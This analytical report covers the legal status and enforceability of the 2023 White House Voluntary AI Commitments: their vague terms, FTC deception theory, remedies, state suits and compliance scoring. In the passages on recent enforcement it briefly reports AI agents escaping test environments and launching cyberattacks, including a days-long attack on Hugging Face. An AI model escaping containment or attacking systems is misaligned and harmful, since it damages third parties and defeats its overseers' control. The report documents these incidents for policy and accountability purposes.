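# Legal status and enforceability of the White House Voluntary AI Commitments

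## What the companies promised and what legal form it took

The White House Voluntary AI Commitments are eight public promises about the testing, security and transparency of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Sixteen companies made them to the administration of President Joe Biden between July 2023 and July 2024. The promises mainly concern generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. No law required the companies to make them, and the text contains no penalty for breaking them and names no one to check compliance.

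### The signatories and the eight commitments

The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (July 21, 2023) lists the first seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on September 12 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple followed in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). Elon Musk's xAI is not publicly known to have signed, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

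The full text first appeared in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In it the companies commit to:

1. test their models through internal and external red-teaming, that is, by trying to make a system fail or cause harm;
2. work toward sharing information on risks with other companies and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that a trained model runs on) against hackers and insiders;
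4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar means for users to recognize AI-generated audio and images;
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses suit them;
7. prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop and deploy AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an early analysis, pointed out that the announcement left out open-sourcing and the principles for deciding whether to release a model. Signatories did not promise to withhold a model that they find dangerous in testing.

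### Definite promises and vague ones

A promise is easier to enforce if outsiders can tell whether the company has kept it. The reporting commitment is the easiest to check. Signatories "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", and the reports should include the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks and the results of adversarial testing. If a signatory releases a covered model without publishing a report, outsiders can see the breach. The red-teaming commitment is nearly as definite. The companies promise a testing regime, which must draw on independent experts, for all major public releases of covered models. Other commitments, such as restricting model weights to staff whose jobs require access, are specific but hard to check from outside.

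Almost any conduct would satisfy the vaguest promises. A company that commits to "prioritize" research on societal risks has not said how much research it will do or what will rank below that research. In the same passage, the signatories commit "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams and to protecting children.

The watermarking commitment covers only content from systems that a company introduces "after the watermarking system is developed", and it sets no deadline for developing that system. A company still working on its watermark therefore does not yet have to mark anything under the commitment.

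Even the definite promises are loosely specified. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) noted that the text sets no common series of tests for red-teaming, no precise watermarking standard, and no rule on how often or in how much detail companies must report. The complaint about frequency seems overstated, since the companies promised a report for each significant release, but the text does leave the level of detail open. Companies may also withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities if they judge disclosure irresponsible. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) concluded that the wording provides no "decidable criteria" for fulfilment. They had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score any company.

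The September signatories' version, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), is looser still. Companies need to attend to the listed dangers, such as biological and cyber risks, only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". They accept red-teaming consistent with their "contractual obligations", so a company that has promised a customer confidentiality could cite that contract to limit outside testing.

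The fact sheets are broader than the commitments they summarize. In both the July and September fact sheets, the White House wrote that the companies would test "their AI systems before their release". The red-teaming commitment itself covers only particular models and does not contain the words "before their release". The public mostly heard the broader version. In *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, O'Brien and Miller (2023) told Associated Press readers that the commitments were meant to ensure that products are safe before companies release them. Anyone who alleges a breach will have to choose which statement to rely on.

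### Which models the commitments cover

Five of the eight commitments (red-teaming, weight security, rewards for finding flaws, watermarking and public reports) apply only to models "within scope". In July 2023 that meant generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so these five commitments covered no product then on the market. Examples of the frontier included OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2.

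In September the threshold changed to the signatory's own most advanced model. If a company whose best model trails GPT-4 releases a better one that still trails GPT-4, the September wording commits it to red-teaming and a report, which the July wording did not. The change made sense for the companies that joined in September, because several were not competing to build the most powerful model and might never have released one that met the July test.

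Neither version defines "overall more powerful", although a model can lead at writing code and lag at everything else. "Current" is also ambiguous. If it means current at the date of signing, nearly every major model that the signatories release today is in scope, because the industry surpassed GPT-4 long ago. If it means current at the time of each release, only a new leader is in scope, and a cheaper or smaller model never is. The list of named 2023 models favors the first reading, while the word "frontier" suggests the second. A complaint would be safest if it concerned a flagship model that outperformed everything before it, since that model is in scope on any reading.

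It is also unclear which version applies to each company. According to Wang and colleagues, the White House modified the scope in September, but the September text contains no statement that it replaces the July one for the first seven companies. The announcement about Apple does not specify a version.

### Why the document is not law, and whether it is a contract

The July 2023 text is "a list of commitments that companies are making". It is not a federal statute, because Congress did not vote on it, or a federal regulation, because no agency issued it under a power Congress had granted. Nor is it an executive order, which is a president's directive to the executive branch. By contrast, Biden's AI order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), opens "By the authority vested in me as President". In the preface to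 the commitments, the administration called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that new laws, rules and oversight would have to follow.

Private promises can still be legally binding if they form a contract. In general, US law requires an agreement between identifiable parties on reasonably definite terms, with each side giving something of value (consideration). The commitments meet these requirements poorly. The text refers to "companies" without naming a signatory or a party on the other side, and it lists nothing the companies receive in return, such as payment, a license or protection from liability.

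The administration gave up nothing in return for the commitments. It announced in the preface that it would "continue to take executive action and pursue bipartisan legislation", which undercuts the argument that the companies gained an informal promise to hold off regulating them. The companies got favorable publicity from a White House event, but nobody promised it in exchange for the commitments, so it is not consideration.

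A plaintiff is also hard to find. The federal government is the closest to a counterparty, but it would have to prove a bargain that the text does not contain. A customer or a member of the public would need to show that the parties meant to give outsiders a right to sue, and no passage supports that. The fallback is promissory estoppel, under which courts sometimes enforce a promise without an exchange because someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. A business that chose a model because its developer had promised outside testing might try this, but it would have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on commitments repeatedly described as voluntary. If a signatory copied the commitments into a sales contract, however, they would bind like any other term.

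### The FTC and Section 5

The main legal route is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, enforces it. A company can violate Section 5 by misleading consumers about something that matters to their choices, whether or not it has a contract with them. Within days of the first announcement, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argued in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that the companies had exposed themselves to this power by making their commitments public. The firm wrote that the FTC had previously found that failing to keep certain public promises may be an unfair or deceptive practice, and had warned that it would monitor what generative AI companies said in public. Some signatories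 have also repeated the promises in their own name. OpenAI, for example, reproduced the text on its website in *Moving AI governance forward*.

### Whether the commitments still stand

In both versions, the companies use the same sentence to state that they intend the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". "Intend" is weaker than a promise to continue. There is no procedure for withdrawing, and nobody is assigned to decide when the condition is met.

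The companies intended the commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. A signatory that wanted to be free of the commitments could argue that this has already happened, because the text refers to "regulations" and not to federal regulations, and California and the European Union now have binding AI rules. California's SB 53, a safety and transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, overlaps with several commitments. Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements (2026) covers how the company assesses cyber and biological risks, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. The EU AI Act adds duties on testing, cybersecurity and marking AI-generated content.

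The argument that state and EU rules have not ended the commitments is stronger, at least for the commitments as a whole. The White House issued the document, and its preface describes a path through federal executive action and legislation, so "regulations" most naturally means federal ones. State and EU rules also barely address parts of the list, such as supporting AI for cancer detection. Anthropic treats legal duties and voluntary pledges as compatible. It keeps a voluntary safety policy separate from its compliance framework and says the policy may go beyond what regulation requires. A middle reading is possible, in which each commitment lapses when a law covers its subject. The testing and security promises would then lapse first, and the vaguest ones would last longest.

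No federal rule has filled the gap. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Trump administration's March 2026 policy framework only makes recommendations to Congress, and its December 2025 order seeks to counter state AI laws. The June 2026 order sets up government review of new models but relies on companies' cooperation and disclaims any mandatory licensing, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). State laws may not be a stable basis for the argument either, because broad ones will likely still face claims that federal authority overrides them, CIO Dive reported.

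The Biden administration did not treat its October 2023 order as the "regulations" in question, though the order might seem a better candidate because it required some developers to report to the government. Nine months after the order, the administration was still collecting signatures to the commitments, and it described the order as having "built on" them.

President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025. This ended the reporting duty but did not affect the commitments. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists 78 executive actions but not the commitments. Three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump told officials to review everything "taken pursuant to" the revoked order and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions that conflicted with the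 new policy. Fifteen of the 16 companies had signed the commitments before Biden issued his order. Apple signed afterwards, but its promise was not an agency action that an agency head could rescind. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that the commitments "were not undone".

The change of administration removed political pressure. After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would stick to the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about working with government or building responsible AI.

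In March 2025, the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that Anthropic had deleted the White House commitments from the web page where it tracked its voluntary pledges. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the removal was unintentional and that the company was working on a fix. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," he wrote. Consistent with his reply, the version of the page that Anthropic (2025) dated August 28 includes the commitments again, fourth in a list of eight pledges.

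## Bringing a broken commitment as a deception case

The main argument that the commitments are enforceable comes from a July 2023 post by the law firm Kelley Drye, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*. High-level officials from each of the first seven companies had publicly affirmed the commitments at the White House, and some of the companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also announced them on their own websites. According to the firm, the FTC can act on broken public promises made in terms of service, blog posts and public forums, and it had already used this power against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy and advertising codes.

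The law firm Kelley Drye expected the companies to use the loose wording of their commitments as a defense. It replied that the FTC looks at the "net impression" of a statement, the overall message an ordinary consumer takes from it, and does not read it as a contracts lawyer would. The firm added that states have virtually identical powers under their own consumer protection laws. It conceded that words such as "prioritizing" leave some leeway, and that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements. The settlements weaken the argument somewhat, because when a company settles, no judge rules on the theory.

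Kelley Drye was answering advocacy groups and members of Congress who had welcomed the commitments as a first step but wanted enforceable guardrails. Davis Wright Tremaine took a middle position, warning more cautiously about Section 5. Kelley Drye and the critics disagree less than they seem to. The critics are right that the document creates no legal duty to test a model, but Kelley Drye's argument is about whether a company may mislead people about its testing, which it says a company may not do.

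### The elements of deception

Under its *Policy Statement on Deception*, the FTC (1983) must show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. It does not have to show that the company actually deceived anyone. The words of an express claim establish its meaning. For an implied claim, the FTC looks at the whole document and the nature of the transaction, and sometimes needs outside evidence such as a consumer survey.

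The FTC then asks how a consumer acting reasonably would understand the claim. If a company aims a claim at a particular group, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, so it would expect a hospital's purchasing department to know more than a teenager. A company is liable if its statement has two reasonable interpretations and one is false. It can still be liable for a false headline when the fine print is accurate. The FTC generally does not pursue puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously.

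Finally, the claim must be material, meaning likely to affect what a consumer buys or does. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. Where no presumption applies, it may need evidence, such as a survey or proof that buyers pay more for a product with the advertised feature. It does not have to prove actual injury, as the US advertisers' association noted in an outline of FTC law (ANA, 2025).

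### A new model without outside testing

Suppose a signatory releases a model that outperforms everything else on the market. Its own staff tested the model, but no outside expert did. The company's website still displays the commitments, including the one on internal and external red-teaming.

To show that a company made a statement, the FTC would do best to start with the company's own web page repeating the commitments. There the company speaks for itself, near where it sells its products, whereas the White House document refers only to "companies" and the White House fact sheets are the government's words. A case against a signatory that never repeated the commitments would be harder, although its officials' appearance at the White House would still be some evidence.

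**Likelihood to mislead.** A reasonable reader of the page would conclude that outsiders had tested the new model. If the company had hired one contractor for a week, it could argue that this was external testing, since the text sets no minimum, but here it hired nobody. It might still reply that outside testing would follow later, because only the fact sheets mention testing before release. That reply is weak because most people who hear that a company tests its products assume it does so before selling them.

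The FTC could presume that the claim is material both because it is express and because it concerns safety. The company would answer that people choose a chatbot for its price and quality and have never heard of red-teaming. Business customers are better witnesses for the FTC than consumers. If a bank asked about outside testing before it signed a contract, that would be good evidence that the claim affected its purchase.

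The July 2023 scope clause clearly covers the flagship model. If the model were cheaper and weaker, the company could argue that the clause never covered it. The FTC could respond that consumers understood the company to be saying simply that it has its models tested. That response would be less convincing if the scope clause appeared prominently on the same page as the commitment.

A published model report that mentions no outside testers suggests that the company skipped the external testing it committed to, but the company may have used testers and left them out of the report. Unlike a journalist or a watchdog group, the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which would compel the company to hand over its testing contracts and internal messages.

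On these facts the FTC has a plausible case. A case based on the commitment to "prioritize" research on societal risks would be much weaker. That statement is just as public and has no scope clause, but it is hard to say what a reasonable consumer would take it to mean. Few customers would choose a model because of it, so the company could contest materiality even if the FTC invoked its presumption for express claims. The biggest problem is proof, since the FTC would have to show that the company fell short of a baseline, and the text doesn't set one. Only an extreme case might succeed, for example if a company ended all its research on societal risks but kept advertising that it prioritized it.

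### Objections to the theory

The companies made the commitments to the government, and buyers were not obviously the audience. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), from a technology policy think tank, gives a further reason to doubt that the commitments matter to buyers. The FTC presumes that express claims are material because a business would not pay to advertise something its customers do not care about, but a company that speaks under political pressure, for instance at a congressional hearing, has another reason to speak. The comments conclude that the FTC could not base a deception claim on such statements.

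That conclusion goes too far. If the presumption for express claims does not apply, the FTC can still rely on the presumption for safety claims or produce evidence of what customers wanted. It is also unclear how much pressure the companies were under, since xAI is not publicly known to have signed and no penalty against it was announced. The objection is strongest for a signatory that attended the event and never mentioned the commitments again, but weak for one that voluntarily posted them on its website, where customers could read them.

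The First Amendment raises another difficulty, because it gives the FTC much less room to act against speech that isn't commercial. Commercial speech, at its core, proposes a transaction. The FTC's enforcement policy on disguised advertising (FTC, 2016) covers only commercial speech. Szóka and colleagues cite *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision that considered whether a text was an advertisement, whether it referred to a specific product and whether the speaker had an economic motive. No single factor was enough, but together they pointed to commercial speech. A model's launch page that advertises outside testing would probably qualify, but a policy essay about responsible AI that happens to list the commitments might not.

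California's highest court took a broad view of commercial speech in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), holding that the category could include Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, even though many appeared in press releases and letters rather than ordinary advertisements. The US Supreme Court took up Nike's appeal but dismissed it without deciding the question. The California decision does not settle how a federal court would treat an FTC case.

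TechFreedom and the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wrote their comments about a different FTC proposal, on the accuracy of chatbots' answers. Both argue that the FTC cannot judge whether an AI system is accurate or unbiased without judging the content of its speech. This argument does not easily extend to red-teaming, because the FTC can find out whether an outside expert tested a model without judging what the model writes. ICLE accepts that the agency may investigate whether AI providers "honor their concrete representations". TechFreedom likewise seems to approve of a court decision that found a book's advertising misleading because it said a diabetes protocol had nothing to do with diet, when part of the protocol was about diet.

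Both groups also give signatories a defense for the vaguer commitments. Szóka and colleagues cite a 2020 federal appeals court decision that treated YouTube's lofty statements about free expression as opinion or puffery. ICLE stresses that AI companies' terms of service warn users about inaccurate outputs. Those warnings would not help a company in the red-teaming case, since a user can know that a chatbot makes mistakes and still believe that outsiders tested it.

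A promise about the future is not false just because the company later breaks it, and this seems to be the hardest objection to answer. A company that sincerely planned outside testing in 2023 and dropped the plan in 2026 did not lie in 2023. The FTC does list "failure to perform promised services" among the practices it has found deceptive, but its policy statement ties this to services promised under a warranty or contract, and the commitments are unlikely to qualify as either.

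The FTC can avoid this problem by focusing on what the company communicates when it releases the model. If the company leaves the promise on its website after it has stopped testing, customers will reasonably think that it still tests. The FTC would not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Restatements of the promise are even better evidence. When Anthropic's co-founder wrote in March 2025 that the company continued to follow the commitments, he was describing its present conduct, and a statement like that is false when published if the company is not doing what it describes. The same reasoning protects a company that openly withdraws. If it announces that it no longer uses outside testers and then releases a model, later customers have little ground for complaint.

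### Remedies

A win for the FTC might not lead to any red-teaming. The usual result of a deception case is an order to stop misrepresenting the facts, and a company could obey it by deleting the promise. The agency might obtain more, such as a testing program with outside assessments, but only if the company agreed to it in a consent order or a court found it justified.

The FTC would find it difficult to recover money over a broken commitment. For decades it used Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to ask federal courts to make companies repay consumers or surrender their profits. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) allows injunctions but not these payments. The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19 if a company has broken an FTC rule. Otherwise it must first win a final administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable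 person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. No FTC rule covers promises about AI testing, so a case about the commitments would have to take the administrative route. The agency would also have to work out what customers lost because a model lacked outside testing.

Civil penalties are not generally available for a first deception under Section 5. They become available when a company:

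- violates a final FTC order, including a consent order;
- knowingly breaks an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices;
- knowingly does what the FTC has already found unlawful in a litigated order, even one against another company.

The maximum is more than $50,000 per violation. For a signatory, the main danger of a consent order is therefore the next broken promise.

Recent settlements range from limits on a company's claims to monetary payments. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes an order that bars Workado from making false or unsupported claims, after the FTC accused it of overstating how well its software detects AI-written text. Air AI faces an $18 million judgment under a proposed order, but the FTC accused it of misleading entrepreneurs about earnings and refunds, an area where the agency's rules allow it to seek money. A company can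 also agree to pay in a settlement. One media conglomerate agreed to pay $880,000 over an advertising service that supposedly listened to consumers' conversations but, according to the FTC, consisted of resold email lists.

State law may be the greater financial threat. PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation in its suit against OpenAI, as well as damages and the surrender of profits. The state can seek penalties without first obtaining an order that OpenAI then violates. Some state consumer laws also let customers sue, which Section 5 does not.

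### Whether the FTC would act

Since 2025, the FTC has become more reluctant to restrict AI products, but no more reluctant to pursue false statements about them. Its clearest retreat concerned Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. In 2024 the agency accused Rytr of giving users the means to produce fake consumer reviews, and Rytr accepted an order that barred it from offering a review-writing service. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, warning that penalizing a developer for what others might do with its tool could chill innovation, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*.

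Ferguson later became chair. In July 2025 the Trump administration told the FTC, in its AI Action Plan, to review past orders that might unduly burden AI innovation, and in December 2025 the agency set the Rytr order aside. According to DiResta, the agency concluded that the complaint had not described a violation of Section 5. The reversal does little to weaken a deception case based on the commitments, because the FTC had not alleged that Rytr itself created deceptive marketing, whereas a signatory that advertises outside testing and skips it would be accused of making a deceptive claim itself.

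On July 1, 2026, the FTC published a proposed policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems. It would treat a company as potentially deceptive if it steers its system's answers toward an undisclosed goal, such as an ideological one, when users expect accuracy. The proposal does not cover safety testing, but its reasoning is useful to anyone who wants to enforce the commitments. The FTC inferred what consumers expect partly from general marketing language, such as OpenAI's remark that it is working to make AI "more useful and reliable". If the FTC is prepared to find a claim in such language, it should easily find one in a promise of external red-teaming. TechFreedom and ICLE object to inferring claims from general marketing language, so a court may not accept this reasoning.

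The FTC has since opened an investigation of the companies themselves. On September 30, 2026, it confirmed that it was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers, in an inquiry that began over the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the inquiry also covers METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

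On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI, each more than 50 pages long. An FTC spokesperson confirmed them the next day, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wants documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. Curi's source said the FTC also plans to make top executives testify. The request for marketing materials suggests the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they did, which is also how a deception case over the commitments would proceed.

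Even so, the FTC is unlikely to base a deception case mainly on the 2023 commitments. None of the eight commits companies to containing experimental models during testing, when the recent incidents occurred. Leading developers also made new safety commitments at the White House in late September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce those too, and an administration that revoked Biden's AI order has more reason to defend a pledge it arranged itself.

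### Cases and complaints so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have brought an enforcement case based on the 2023 commitments, and the FTC has not publicly cited them as a ground for its investigation. Alston & Bird noted that the FTC had reportedly opened an earlier inquiry into OpenAI before the company signed, so the commitments cannot have prompted that inquiry. *In re OpenAI* (2024), a complaint by the privacy group EPIC, may be the closest private attempt to get the FTC to act. It accused OpenAI of unfair and deceptive practices and invoked Biden's AI order and the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*.

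State attorneys general have moved faster than the FTC. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, accusing them of concealing serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By mid-October, eight states had filed suits accusing the company of harming children and deceiving adults (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*).

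California's suit of November 16, 2026 comes closest to testing Kelley Drye's theory. It follows an attack in July, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. It calls those assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

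If the court accepts that a developer's public assurances about safety can mislead consumers under California law, a later plaintiff could make the same argument about a promise of external red-teaming. A ruling for OpenAI because such assurances are too general, or are not commercial speech, would also weaken deception claims based on most of the eight commitments.

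## Finding out whether a commitment was kept

An enforcer accusing a signatory of deception has to show that the company's conduct did not match its words. Most of the evidence is inside the company, and the commitments provide no monitor, auditor or reporting schedule for collecting it. Wang and colleagues call this a design flaw, since the White House created no mechanism for checking what companies did or for informing the public. The Biden administration said only that it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities".

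The FTC may not always have to prove that a claim is false. Its order against Workado also covered unsupported claims, and a company that advertised outside testing but had no record of it would have a similar problem. The agency can demand those records, but it first needs a reason to look, which will usually come from the company's own publications or an insider.

### What outsiders can see

Bug bounties, or rewards for finding flaws, are nearly as easy to check as public reports, since a company has to publicize a bounty to attract anyone. Outsiders can also test a watermark if the company releases a tool for detecting it.

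Outsiders can see only part of companies' red-teaming, research on societal risks and work on problems such as cancer, because companies choose what to include in the papers and test summaries they publish. Grant Fergusson of EPIC complained in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that outsiders don't see the results of red-teaming or exactly what companies test for.

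The commitments to protect model weights and to share information privately are the hardest to check. A company that fully described its defenses would help attackers, so some secrecy is reasonable, but the first public sign of poor security might then be a theft. The recipient of shared information could confirm that a company had passed something on, but would not know what it had held back.

### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

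Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on March 25, 2025 without a safety report. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) judged that the model was almost certainly within the scope of the commitments, and Google had said that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Anyone could already use the model for free, but Google's head of product for Gemini explained the missing report by calling the release "experimental", according to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the AI race.

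According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, a six-page report came out three weeks after the release and a longer one in late June. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

The reporting commitment sets no deadline, so Google can argue that a late report still counts. Calling the model "experimental" is a weaker defense, because the model was open to everyone. Customers would probably expect safety information to arrive with the product, and that expectation supports a claim of deception more than a claim that Google broke the commitment as written.

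OpenAI made a different argument in 2025 when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. That argument is plausible under the July 2023 scope clause. Anyone could see that both reports were missing, but Google's omission looks much more like a breach.

The same episode shows how little outsiders learn about external testing. Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether it had submitted the model to British or American government evaluators. In August, 60 UK lawmakers accused the company of breaking a separate pledge from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google then said the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. The statement Nolan quotes has no dates, so readers can't tell from it whether the testing came before the release.

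### The one-year reviews

The first systematic checks came in July 2024, a year after the commitments were made. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment, and all except Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less progress on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders and public reporting. Her review relied heavily on the companies' answers, although outside researchers commented on them.

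Transformer called adherence "patchy" the same month. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, said most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often weakly. The bounty programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, but he thought even such a narrow program arguably complied. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger listed in the red-teaming commitment. Meta confirmed it ran no specific test for this but said it assessed autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor.

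Some of the most useful evidence came from an OpenAI whistleblower, who told the Washington Post that the company rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. No public document would have revealed this, but the account would not prove a breach of the red-teaming commitment, which sets no minimum length for testing.

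### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Wang and colleagues produced the most detailed assessment of the commitments, scoring all 16 signatories on their 30 indicators. They counted only documents that the companies had published by December 31, 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analyses. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship.

The average score was 53%, though other versions of the paper give 52% or 54%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, or four indicators, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September.

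The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. This is partly because the scoring method counted membership as evidence of information sharing.

| Commitment | Average score | Indicator that the fewest companies met |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92% | Marking audio (14 of 16) |
| Public reporting | 64% | Reporting safety evaluations, and reporting adversarial test results (5 each) |
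| Research on societal risks | 55% | Empowering trust and safety teams (2) |
| Information sharing | 53% | Sharing with government (2) |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Covering every listed risk (2) |
| Help with society's problems | 35% | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |
| Rewards for finding flaws | 34% | Setting up a dedicated bounty, contest or prize (4) |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Running a program to detect insider threats (1) |

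The watermarking figure overstates how well the companies did, because half of them had no models that generate images or audio and received full marks by default. On model weights, 11 companies scored zero. The 17% average counts Palantir as one of them, but the paper's charts give Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23%.

For the indicator on restricting model weights to staff who need them, Wang and colleagues awarded the point only if a company had published a statement specifically about access to weights. Restrictions on data or code did not count. Cohere had written that only employees who needed cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools for their work could use them, but it scored 0 because cloud infrastructure is not the same as weights. Anthropic also scored 0 because its policy discussed access management without specifically applying it to weights.

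Google scored 1 for controls that limit access to necessary personnel. But Google's statement, as Wang and colleagues summarize it, does not mention weights either, so it is hard to see why Google passed and Cohere failed.

Two of the four researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 76% of the time. Two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time, which suggests that the scores depended a good deal on judgment. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments. All four discussed the indicators in dispute and settled on a score for each.

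### Missing evidence and broken promises

A score of 0 means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the reporting commitment required companies to publish anything, so a signatory could keep the other seven without telling anyone. The 11 zeros on weight security may reflect poor security, good security that the companies did not disclose, or a mixture. Some signatories barely develop models and have few weights to protect.

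A score of zero comes closer to showing a breach when the commitment was to report publicly, because the company promised to publish the missing document. Google, for example, described three kinds of external testing in its Gemini technical report but left out the promised results, and Amazon did the same with its red-teaming. An enforcer could cite those omissions as evidence of a breach.

Even these zero scores need to be checked against the commitment's text. IBM and Cohere published some safety evaluations but received no credit because these did not cover severe dangers such as biological weapons. The commitment covers tests of dangerous capabilities only as far as a company can responsibly disclose them. The July 2023 scope clause also excluded any flagship model less powerful than GPT-4, regardless of what its report omitted.

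A score of 1 doesn't prove compliance either, because it depends on what the company wrote about itself. Meta's work with child-safety organizations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. OpenAI received full marks for rewarding people who find flaws, but Stein-Perlman had said in July 2024 that its bounty program excluded problems with its models. OpenAI may have changed the program before the December cutoff, or the two assessments may have applied different standards.

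The scores mainly help an enforcer decide which questions to ask. A company's own claims of success may be more useful, because an agency can compare them with the company's records. Salesforce counted its bounty program toward the commitments without specifying that the program covered AI systems. Meta counted its public model documentation as information sharing, but Wang and colleagues did not, because they required sharing beyond public disclosure.

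Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also want commitments to fit each company's role, so that a firm that mostly uses other developers' models does not promise to guard weights it does not have. Finally, they recommend public verification, such as a report six months after signing that separates new measures from those the company would have taken anyway. They praise Anthropic's page tracking its pledges as a model for other companies, but note that it does not establish that Anthropic met their standard.

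### Assessments from 2026

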